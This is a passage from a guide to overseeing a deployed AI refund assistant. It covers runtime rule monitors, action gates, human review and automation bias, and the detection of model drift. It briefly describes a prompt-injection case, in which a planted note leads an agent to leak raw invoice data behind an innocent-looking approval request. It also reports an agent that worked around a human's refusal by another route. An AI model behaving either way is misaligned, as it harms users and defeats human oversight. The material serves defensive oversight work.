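Operators who don't use AWS can build a similar monitor themselves. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a family of algorithms that needs only a system's inputs and outputs. It can check actions as they happen or in old logs.

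TRAC uses rules written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The retailer's rule "no refund before identity is confirmed" becomes

(¬refund U confirmed) ∨ □¬refund,

where ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and □ "always". In words, either there is no refund until the customer's identity is confirmed, or there is never a refund at all. The second half is necessary because "until" in this logic requires the confirmation to happen eventually. Without it, a customer who only asked about opening hours could never satisfy the rule.

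A *labeller*, which can be ordinary code or a language model, then reads each step and records which of the two events, "refund" and "confirmed", has occurred. After every step, the monitor rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the conversation must satisfy, a technique called *progression*.

| Step | What happens | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for a refund | None | Still open |
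| 2 | The assistant looks up the order | None | Still open |
| 3 | The assistant calls the payment function | Refund | Violated |

If the customer had entered a correct one-time code at step 3, the label would have been "confirmed", the verdict would have changed to "satisfied", and the assistant could have paid at step 4. To prevent a violation rather than only report it, the monitor has to read the payment call before the payment software acts on it, so that the gate can refuse the call.

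Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's verdicts are final if the labels are perfect, so nothing that happens after a "violated" verdict can satisfy the rule. This guarantee depends on the labels, which can be wrong. A language model might label "you checked my ID yesterday" as a confirmation, so the retailer should take this label directly from its identity software. The simple rule also stays satisfied once anyone has confirmed an identity, even if the conversation moves to a different account. The AWS post on writing rules has a stricter version for money transfers, which requires identity verification for the same account within the previous 15 minutes.

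TRAC can also act before a violation. It samples several possible continuations of the agent's behaviour and counts how many would break a rule within the next few steps. Suppose the retailer has set the threshold for intervention at 25%, and the assistant pays without an identity check in four of ten continuations. The software then intervenes in one of three ways. It can generate several outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, add a reminder of the unmet rule to the prompt, or replace the output with one from a safer model.

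### How well TRAC worked

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC in three text-based simulations: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and carrying out school science experiments. They first compared it with language models that read the whole log and looked for violations on their own. TRAC found violations more reliably than the largest of these models, even when it used small models as labellers. Giving the largest models the correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising them.

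A separate test on artificial logs supports this. Models had to decide whether one event had followed another, with a gap of 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and were close to guessing at longer gaps. The leading models handled this simple rule well but became less accurate over long gaps when the rule was more complex.

The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the researchers used TRAC with perfect labels to determine the right answers. TRAC could therefore lose marks only when its labeller made mistakes, while the other models also lost marks when they read the English version of a rule differently from the formula.

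In the test of interventions, the agents received the rules at every step and still broke some of them, which is further evidence that instructions alone don't reliably prevent violations. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. But no single intervention was always best, and some violations remained. The researchers also chose models that broke rules fairly often, so the interventions may help a more capable model less.

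Each sampled continuation takes extra model calls. Ferrando notes that such predictions may be too slow for systems that must respond immediately, and suggests falling back on ordinary monitoring when the predictions are unreliable. For the retailer, prediction probably isn't worth the extra computation, because its gate can block a payment without it.

### AWS's claim of mathematical proof

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service for writing and enforcing such rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs. Greenlight then checks the rules with *automated reasoning*, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and facts. This check searches for conflicts between the rules and for routes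 to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Staff approve the rules, and software outside the agent enforces them.

Garman claimed on stage that the logic makes it impossible for an agent to break a specified rule. AWS's announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, went further, saying Greenlight makes agents accurate enough to trust with high-stakes tasks. Shawn Bice of AWS was more careful in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said a proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and called Greenlight one tool among several.

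Bice's description is more accurate. If the drafting model copied the mistake about the boots and counted the 30 days from delivery, and staff approved the rule, Greenlight would enforce the wrong date every time. Le Goff points out in *AWS Greenlight veut empêcher un agent IA d'agir avant les vérifications obligatoires* that if the procedure leaves out a necessary check, the software won't add it. Many errors, such as mistaking ordinary wear for a manufacturing fault, break no rule.

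Greenlight therefore solves only part of the problem that Garman used to introduce it. If half the errors in his example broke a rule and the gate stopped all of those without disrupting the task, the success rate over 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to about 61%. There is also little evidence yet from real use. The service is still in preview, and Help Net Security describes what customers such as Delta and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics plan to do with it.

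### What the limits cost

The Standard's *Amazon bets on trust to get businesses using AI agents* quotes Garman as saying that a company that can't trust its agents will use them only for "small, constrained tasks". He was selling a product, but every limit does also stop some legitimate work. So far, better controls haven't removed the need for people. Delta helped develop Greenlight and built its own switch, but people still supervise its agents, MarketBeat reports.

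The retailer can estimate whether a tighter limit is worth having. Suppose sending every refund above $100 to staff would add 144 cases a day. At $4 each, reading them would cost $576. If staff caught one more wrongful payment a day, the retailer would save at most $200, leaving a net cost of at least $376 a day, or about $137,000 a year. The lower limit would also reduce the most the retailer could lose in an hour from $8,000 to $4,000. The assistant would have to pay out wrongly at the full cap for about 34 hours a year before the lower limit paid for itself. An alarm that let staff stop the assistant within an hour or two would be a much cheaper way to reduce the same risk.

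Other limits rarely block legitimate refunds. If the agent can refund only the card used for payment, for example, few customers will need an exception, and staff can handle those who do.

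## Organising human review

The retailer's action gate holds doubtful refunds for staff, but this helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with a case. Human reviewers have a sensitivity and a specificity, like any other check, and in several experiments trained people missed most of the errors. Their performance depended a good deal on what the screen showed and how many cases they had already read.

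### When a person should look

With *approval before use*, an action goes ahead only after a person agrees to it. This suits actions that are permanent or expensive, and rare enough for someone to read each one properly. For the retailer, these might include closing a customer's account or sending an email that doesn't follow a fixed template.

*Reviewing a sample afterwards* suits the 600 refund decisions a day that the retailer accepts automatically. Reading 30 decisions a day costs $120, at $4 each. After 30 days, staff have read 900 decisions. If they find 9 errors, the true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.9%. The sample prevents very little by itself, since at that rate staff see only about one error every three days.

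*Escalated cases* are the 400 a day with confidence scores too low for automatic acceptance. The reviewer should take over the decision in these cases, which may mean asking the customer for a second photograph. If the screen shows the assistant's decision above a large "approve" button, staff will tend to approve the case as a matter of routine.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions and discount evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. A clerk who approves the refund for the boots despite the purchase date on the screen makes a commission error. A clerk who fails to check for an earlier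 refund on the same order, because the assistant didn't mention one, makes an omission error.

Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

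Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

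The researchers gave half the physicians recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether physicians do worse with flawed recommendations than with none.

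Both experiments used far more wrong advice than most operators would tolerate. When advice is wrong less often, people adopt fewer errors in total. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting its error made a pathologist less accurate in 12 of those. The balance of harm and benefit was worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathologists judged, before and after seeing AI advice, whether a measurement exceeded 25%. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, and right advice corrected a wrong judgment in only 29.

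### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue appears to be common among users of AI agents. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

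Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If the retailer's staff made no mistakes, they would still uphold 366 of the 400 escalated decisions, or 91.5%.

To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review would have added almost nothing, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

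Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making automated approval the default. The testers' own files were also not at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But that doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

Users seem to read plans more closely than individual permission requests. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. Some who reject a plan presumably just want a different one, but the gap suggests that an operator should ask for fewer, more substantial approvals. For example, the retailer's assistant could ask once about the whole resolution of a complaint instead of asking separately about the refund, the replacement and the email.

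### When people add accuracy and when they subtract it

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

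The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance below the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One research group found both patterns with the same experimental design. People scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

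Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. Still, the two analyses reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

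This is a reason for the retailer not to have staff review every decision. The assistant is right in 99% of the 600 decisions with high confidence scores and in 91.5% of the other 400. If staff working alone would get 95% right in both groups, their review is likely to add errors to the first group and remove errors from the second. Sending only the 400 to staff divides the work between them and the assistant. The 2026 analysis links this kind of division to better results, although it can't show that the division caused them. The retailer should check the 95% figure by having staff decide some cases from each group without the assistant, because staff may also be less accurate on the 400.

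### What the reviewer sees

An approval prompt can leave out the fact that makes an action wrong. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing what went into the file.

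The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to one of four screens. Each volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
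| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of reorganising those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study was exploratory, and half the requests were unsafe, far more than a reviewer would normally see.

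The retailer's screen could show "Requested 37 days after purchase; limit 30 days", followed by the policy clause and the customer's message. The order software should produce the first line, because the assistant might repeat its mistake and count the days from delivery instead of purchase.

Evidence from the model needs more caution. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then see an AI system's answer with citations and revise their own if they wished. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases without a citation that seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 with one. A refund clerk might similarly abandon a correct decision when the model cites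 a real policy clause that doesn't apply to the case.

Showing the model's verdict and confidence can also encourage people to rely on it too much. Raters checking facts in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) relied too much on the model when they saw both, but not when they saw only evidence or arguments for both answers. A warning from other models may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, in which half the cases came with wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light would help less with errors that all the models share.

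### Whether to judge before seeing the model's answer

If a clerk decides first, the assistant can't influence that decision, and the retailer can see where the two disagree. If clerks are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent of the assistant's, the clerk and the assistant would disagree on about 51 of the 400 cases, which a manager could settle. Both would be wrong in fewer than two cases. In practice, they would both be wrong more often, because an unclear policy misleads people as well as models.

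The argument for this order is stronger than the evidence for it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared 70 clinicians who saw an AI system's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The AI scored 87% by itself, so its influence usually helped, and the trial provides little evidence about the effect of wrong advice. Chanda's physicians also answered first, but still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI.

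The reviewer's opinion can also influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases from the same trial, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it hadn't. The retailer should therefore keep the clerk's opinion out of the assistant's input until both have decided. Blind decisions take longer, so the retailer may want to reserve them for final-sale items and other cases where the assistant is often wrong.

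### Case load, authority and feedback

Overwork harms human review even without AI. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each request for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, with research assistants spending about 14 minutes on each case. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% should have led to a smaller award.

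The same researchers built an AI tool that checks each legal requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the case file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The students had more time than court staff, so the result doesn't show that the tool would make a four-minute review safe.

If the retailer's staff need eight minutes per case, reviewing 400 cases a day takes 53 hours of work. With only four clerks, the retailer should escalate fewer cases or hire more people, because shortening each review would invalidate the catch rate it has measured. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure didn't follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their errors were larger than without time pressure.

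Staff also need the authority to refuse. If refusing takes a written justification and approving takes one click, a clerk with a daily quota will approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. So when a clerk refuses a refund, the retailer's gate should also block store credit or a replacement for the same claim until a person has looked at it.

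Reviewers rarely find out what they missed, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund doesn't complain. When later checks find an error that a clerk missed, the retailer can show the clerk the error and the on-screen detail that should have revealed it. Staff also need to keep in practice. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend that healthcare professionals regularly do high-impact tasks without AI. The retailer could give staff a weekly batch of cases to decide without the assistant, so that they can take over if the retailer switches it off.

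### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A *planted error* is a case with a known mistake that the operator puts among the real ones to see whether reviewers notice it. The retailer reuses wrong decisions from its earlier tests, changes the names and order numbers, and adds five to each day's 400 escalated cases for ten days. Staff know about the planted cases but not which ones they are, and the payment software ignores their decisions on these cases. The additions raise the share of wrong decisions only from 8.5% to 9.6%, too little to make staff noticeably more suspicious.

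If staff catch 35 of the 50, their sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. They would catch about 24 of the 34 real errors in the 400 cases and miss 10. With the 6 errors among the automatically accepted decisions, 16 errors would remain per 1,000 requests, or 1.6%, compared with 4% without any checks. Allowing only for the uncertainty in sensitivity, this rate could be from 1.2% to 2.1%.

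The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Planted errors may well be easier to spot, because each one is based on a mistake that somebody has already found. To test this, a manager can carefully reread 300 escalated decisions that staff upheld. At a sensitivity of 70%, about 8 should be wrong. If the manager finds 16, real errors are probably harder to spot than planted ones, and the true residual rate is above 1.6%.

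It also assumes that staff never overturn a correct decision. If they wrongly overturned 3% of the 366 correct ones, they would add 11 errors, raising the total to 27 per 1,000, or 2.7%. If they overturned more than about one correct decision in 15, the review would add more errors than it removed. The manager should therefore also reread the decisions that staff overturned.

Fifty planted errors are enough to judge the process but too few to judge individual clerks. A clerk who catches 7 out of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. Staff who fear losing their jobs over such a number may also start refusing valid claims to be safe.

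### Whether human review mostly moves the blame

Human review can protect an organisation without protecting its customers. Suppose a retailer gives a clerk four minutes and a fluent explanation from the model to review each refund. When a wrong refund goes through, the clerk's name is in the log. The retailer can then say that a person reviewed it, while the clerk takes the blame for an error that few people would have caught. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work that makes a related point about medicine, where clinicians need to be not only present but also able to judge, with room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene.

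This is true of some human review. If the retailer's staff caught errors at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's study, they would find fewer than 5 of the 34 errors, and 3.5% of all decisions would still be wrong. Reading 400 cases costs $1,600 a day, so catching each error would cost about $350, more than the largest refund the assistant can pay. If staff caught 70% of the errors, catching each one would cost about $67.

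But an operator can measure which of these situations it is in and then change the process. Volunteers who saw more facts approved far fewer unsafe requests, and bad advice misled physicians less when they saw warnings. If its catch rate stays low after such changes, the retailer should drop the review wherever the law allows and spend the money on exact checks.

This reply works only for operators that run the test and act on the result. The retailer also sets the caseload, designs the screen and decides how much time a clerk gets, so it should take responsibility for errors that a conscientious clerk misses.

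## Monitoring the live system and detecting model changes

All the retailer's figures so far, including the assistant's 4% error rate and the 70% of errors that staff catch, describe one period. The customers, the model or the returns policy may have changed since then. To find out whether the figures still hold, the retailer has to keep records of live requests and compare them over time.

### What to record

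Staff should be able to reconstruct what the assistant received for each request, what it did, and what happened afterwards.

| Record | In the refund case | Why the retailer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and photographs | To run the request again later |
| Supplied documents | The order record and the version of the policy page | To tell an outdated page from a misread one |
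| Model version | The name requested and the name the API returned | To link a rise in errors to a change of model |
| Settings | Instructions, reasoning effort and tool definitions | To rule out the retailer's own changes |
| Tool calls | Each lookup and payment, in order, with arguments and results | To find right decisions that the assistant reached the wrong way |
| Output | Decision, sum, policy clause, reply and token counts | To compare one period with another |
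| Check results | Confidence score, failed rules, the gate's decision and the reviewer's | To measure each check |
| Outcome | Appeals, complaints and later corrections | To find errors that every check missed |

Every system that handles a request should log the same request number, or staff can't match a payment to a conversation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides a machine learning system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the servers and the business application. A fault in one layer may first show up in another. If the assistant cites a 14-day limit, the model may have misread the policy, or the retailer's software may have supplied an old page. None of the 94 sources reviewed in the paper covered the whole system.

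Privacy limits how much of this the retailer can keep and who can read it. Customers may include an address in a refund request, or mention an illness to explain a late return. Deleting the name doesn't make the record anonymous, because the time, the product and the complaint can together identify the customer. A reasonable compromise is to let only a few staff read messages and photographs, delete them after a few months, and keep scores, versions and outcomes for longer. The retailer can also rewrite several hundred cases with invented names and addresses and keep those permanently.

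Deleting logs too early can also make a model change harder to investigate. On August 5, 2025, a bug began to degrade some answers from Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had found the causes, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). By then, an operator who deleted logs after 30 days would have had none from before the bug to compare with. Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis by restricting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. An operator's logs may therefore contain examples that the provider's engineers can't look up.

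### What is known about monitoring methods

There is little tested guidance on what to do with these records. In April and May 2025, a NIST centre held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment, the largest with 157 participants, and it also reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, sort the subject into six categories:

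- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service runs consistently
- human factors: whether people find it clear and its outputs good
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

Participants agreed that monitoring is necessary but said trusted standards were lacking, and the report concludes that validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage. One participant said, "It’s often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Obstacles to monitoring functionality included missing labels for correct answers and the difficulty of detecting drift. Nobody had a settled answer to how often an operator should monitor, or who should do it. NIST compiled these views from notes and published papers and did not test any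 methods, so AI 800-4 is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of which methods work.

The later review by Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported tests in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other non-academic sources. An operator should therefore test a monitoring tool before relying on it. The retailer could send a copy of one day's requests to a weaker model and see whether the tool raises an alarm.

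### Monitoring one ability across several uses

Most operators monitor each use of a model separately. Kellogg and colleagues propose *capability-based monitoring* for healthcare, which groups all the uses that depend on the same ability, such as summarising or translating. In their example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations, and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally flag missing information in all three. The hospital has to combine these flags to find that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then shorten the input for all three uses.

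A hypothetical example shows why combining results helps. Suppose a model normally omits something important from 1% of summaries. Staff check 100 summaries from each of three uses and find three omissions in each. Three or more omissions in 100 would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so none of the three results is alarming by itself. Combined, they make nine omissions in 300, and nine or more would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

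Combining results can also hide a problem in one use. If one use had three omissions and the other two had one each, the total of five in 300 would look ordinary. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring, and that nobody has a complete list of abilities to track. They propose the approach but do not test it in an experiment. The retailer could reasonably combine results for summaries of customers' emails and still monitor refund decisions separately.

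### Three kinds of drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, in the model's behaviour, or in what counts as a right answer. Each calls for a different method.

| What changes | Example | How to detect it | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Gift returns rise from 10% to 40% of requests | Counts of request types, languages and message lengths | Whether errors have risen |
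| The served model | The provider replaces or misconfigures the model | A regression set, or a comparison of outputs | Problems with requests unlike the test cases |
| What counts as right | The retailer extends the deadline for Christmas gifts | New labels under the current policy, and appeals | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |

Changes in inputs are the easiest to detect because the retailer doesn't need to know which decisions were right. If gifts normally make up 100 of 1,000 daily requests, the count would usually vary by chance between about 81 and 119, so 140 in one day would stand out. Requests also follow weekly patterns, so the retailer should compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks.

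A change in inputs doesn't prove that errors have risen. Kellogg and colleagues point out that older models, trained for one task on one population, were bound to get worse as that population changed, whereas a general language model was never fitted to the hospital's patients. It may still treat groups of patients differently, in ways that are hard to predict. An unusual number of gift returns is therefore a reason for the retailer to label some of them, but not to conclude that the model is making more errors.

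The correct answers can change even when the inputs and the model stay the same. Suppose the retailer extends the deadline for Christmas gifts to 31 January, but nobody updates the policy page that the assistant receives. The assistant will start refusing valid claims but still score 96% on the old test cases, because their labels follow the old policy. Staff should therefore record which version of the policy each label is based on, and relabel the affected cases whenever the policy changes.

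### Rerunning cases with known answers

A *regression set* is a fixed set of labelled cases that the operator reruns on a schedule and after every change. The retailer can use the 500 cases from its earlier test. At 1.1 cents per request, one run costs $5.50.

Suppose the assistant originally got 20 of the 500 cases wrong. On a later run, it gets 20 cases wrong that it used to get right and 10 right that it used to get wrong, so it now makes 30 errors, or 6%. The other 470 cases didn't change, so they give no evidence of whether the assistant has become better or worse. If it has become neither, each of the 30 changed cases is as likely to be newly fixed as newly broken. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would then occur about 10% of the time (p = 0.10), so the result is suspicious but not conclusive. This calculation is called *McNemar's test*. If 12 cases had broken and 2 had been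 fixed, the total would still be 30 errors, but the evidence that the assistant had become worse would be stronger (p = 0.013).

Some results will change between runs even if the model doesn't. In the earlier test, 25 cases were unstable, each answered wrongly in two runs out of five. Two single runs of the same assistant would differ on about 12 of these cases, with about six newly broken and six newly fixed. The retailer can reduce this noise by running every case five times, for $27.50. Staff should also read the 20 broken cases, because if 15 of them involve gift cards, they have probably found a real fault, whatever the p-value.

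The retailer can also detect changes without labels by replaying logged requests in its test environment, which costs $11 for 1,000 requests. An unchanged assistant would decide about 24 of them differently the second time, so 60 different decisions would be strong evidence of a change. Staff then need to label only those 60 to check whether the assistant has become more or less accurate. Because it can only approve or refuse, exactly one of the two decisions is right in each case. If the old decision was right in 40 cases and the new one in 20, that is evidence that the assistant has become less accurate (p ≈ 0.01).

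### Testing a supposedly unchanged API

Researchers have developed much cheaper tests for whether the model behind an API has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from call to call, so the method compares averages over many calls from two periods. To judge whether a difference could be chance, it shuffles the calls between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data differ at least as much as the real data. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

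They monitored 189 endpoints (each one model from one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They set a high threshold for the live data to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes. No provider confirmed a change. Two that they contacted didn't reply and two declined to share details, although one of the two that declined, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, but with only 6.9 years of combined observation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint a year.

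*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the model's text output, so it works on models that don't return log-probabilities. The method looks for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two first tokens. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model makes one of these tokens much more likely than the other. Suppose the probabilities of the two tokens move from 50% each to 50.5% and 49.5%. At a temperature of 1, detecting the change reliably would take well over 100,000 samples each from before and after it. At 0.01, the favoured token would appear 88% of the time, and a few dozen samples would usually be enough.

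The method finds these prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. It samples five of them 50 times each for reference, then three times each at every later check. In a test on 53 endpoints over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

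An operator of GPT-6 Astra can't use either method as designed, because Astra doesn't return log-probabilities or accept a custom temperature. Its reasoning is also hidden, so the operator can't see the first token it generates. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts to every endpoint and tests whether the pattern of answers has changed.

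Operators who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company also run the risk that the host will save money by serving a smaller model or a *quantised* one, which stores each weight with less precision. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for such substitutions, including cases where only some of the answers come from the quantised model.

None of these methods shows whether a change matters. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the decoded tokens differed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. The retailer can run a cheap test every hour and run its regression set whenever that test flags a possible change.

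### Pinned versions

*Pinning* a model means requesting it by a dated name. This protects against planned upgrades, but the provider can still change the servers, the routing of requests or other software, and any of these changes can affect the answers.

Pinning the model also doesn't prevent changes to the product built around it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent complained about its quality for six weeks in 2026. Three product changes made in March and April caused the problems, affecting different groups of users at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The API and the weights were unaffected, so testing the API would not have revealed the problem. One of the changes cleared the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated this on every later turn, which made the agent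 forgetful and repetitive (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). An operator who relies on a provider's agent should log the agent's software version as well as the model version.

Before a pinned version retires, the retailer can send a copy of each live request to the replacement, with payments disabled, and have staff label only the requests on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 daily requests and each label costs $4, labeling costs $240 a day. This shows which model is better but not how often either is wrong, because staff never see the mistakes that both models make. The retailer should run the comparison for more than a day, since one day's requests may not be typical.

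### Labelling live decisions

A replay can reveal a change in the model, but not a new kind of request or a misunderstood policy. To find these, staff have to label a random sample of current decisions. If they label 50 of the 1,000 decisions made each day, about 30 will come from the 600 that the retailer accepts automatically, and those can replace the 30 that staff already check.

The number of labels needed in each period to detect a change in the error rate from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

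n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% takes about 1,860 labels, or 37 days at 50 labels a day. In that time, the assistant would make about 740 more mistakes than before. Detecting a rise from 4% to 10% takes about 280 labels, or six days.

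A judge model can check every decision and may notice a problem sooner, but only if its own error rates haven't changed.

### Why repeated looks need a different test

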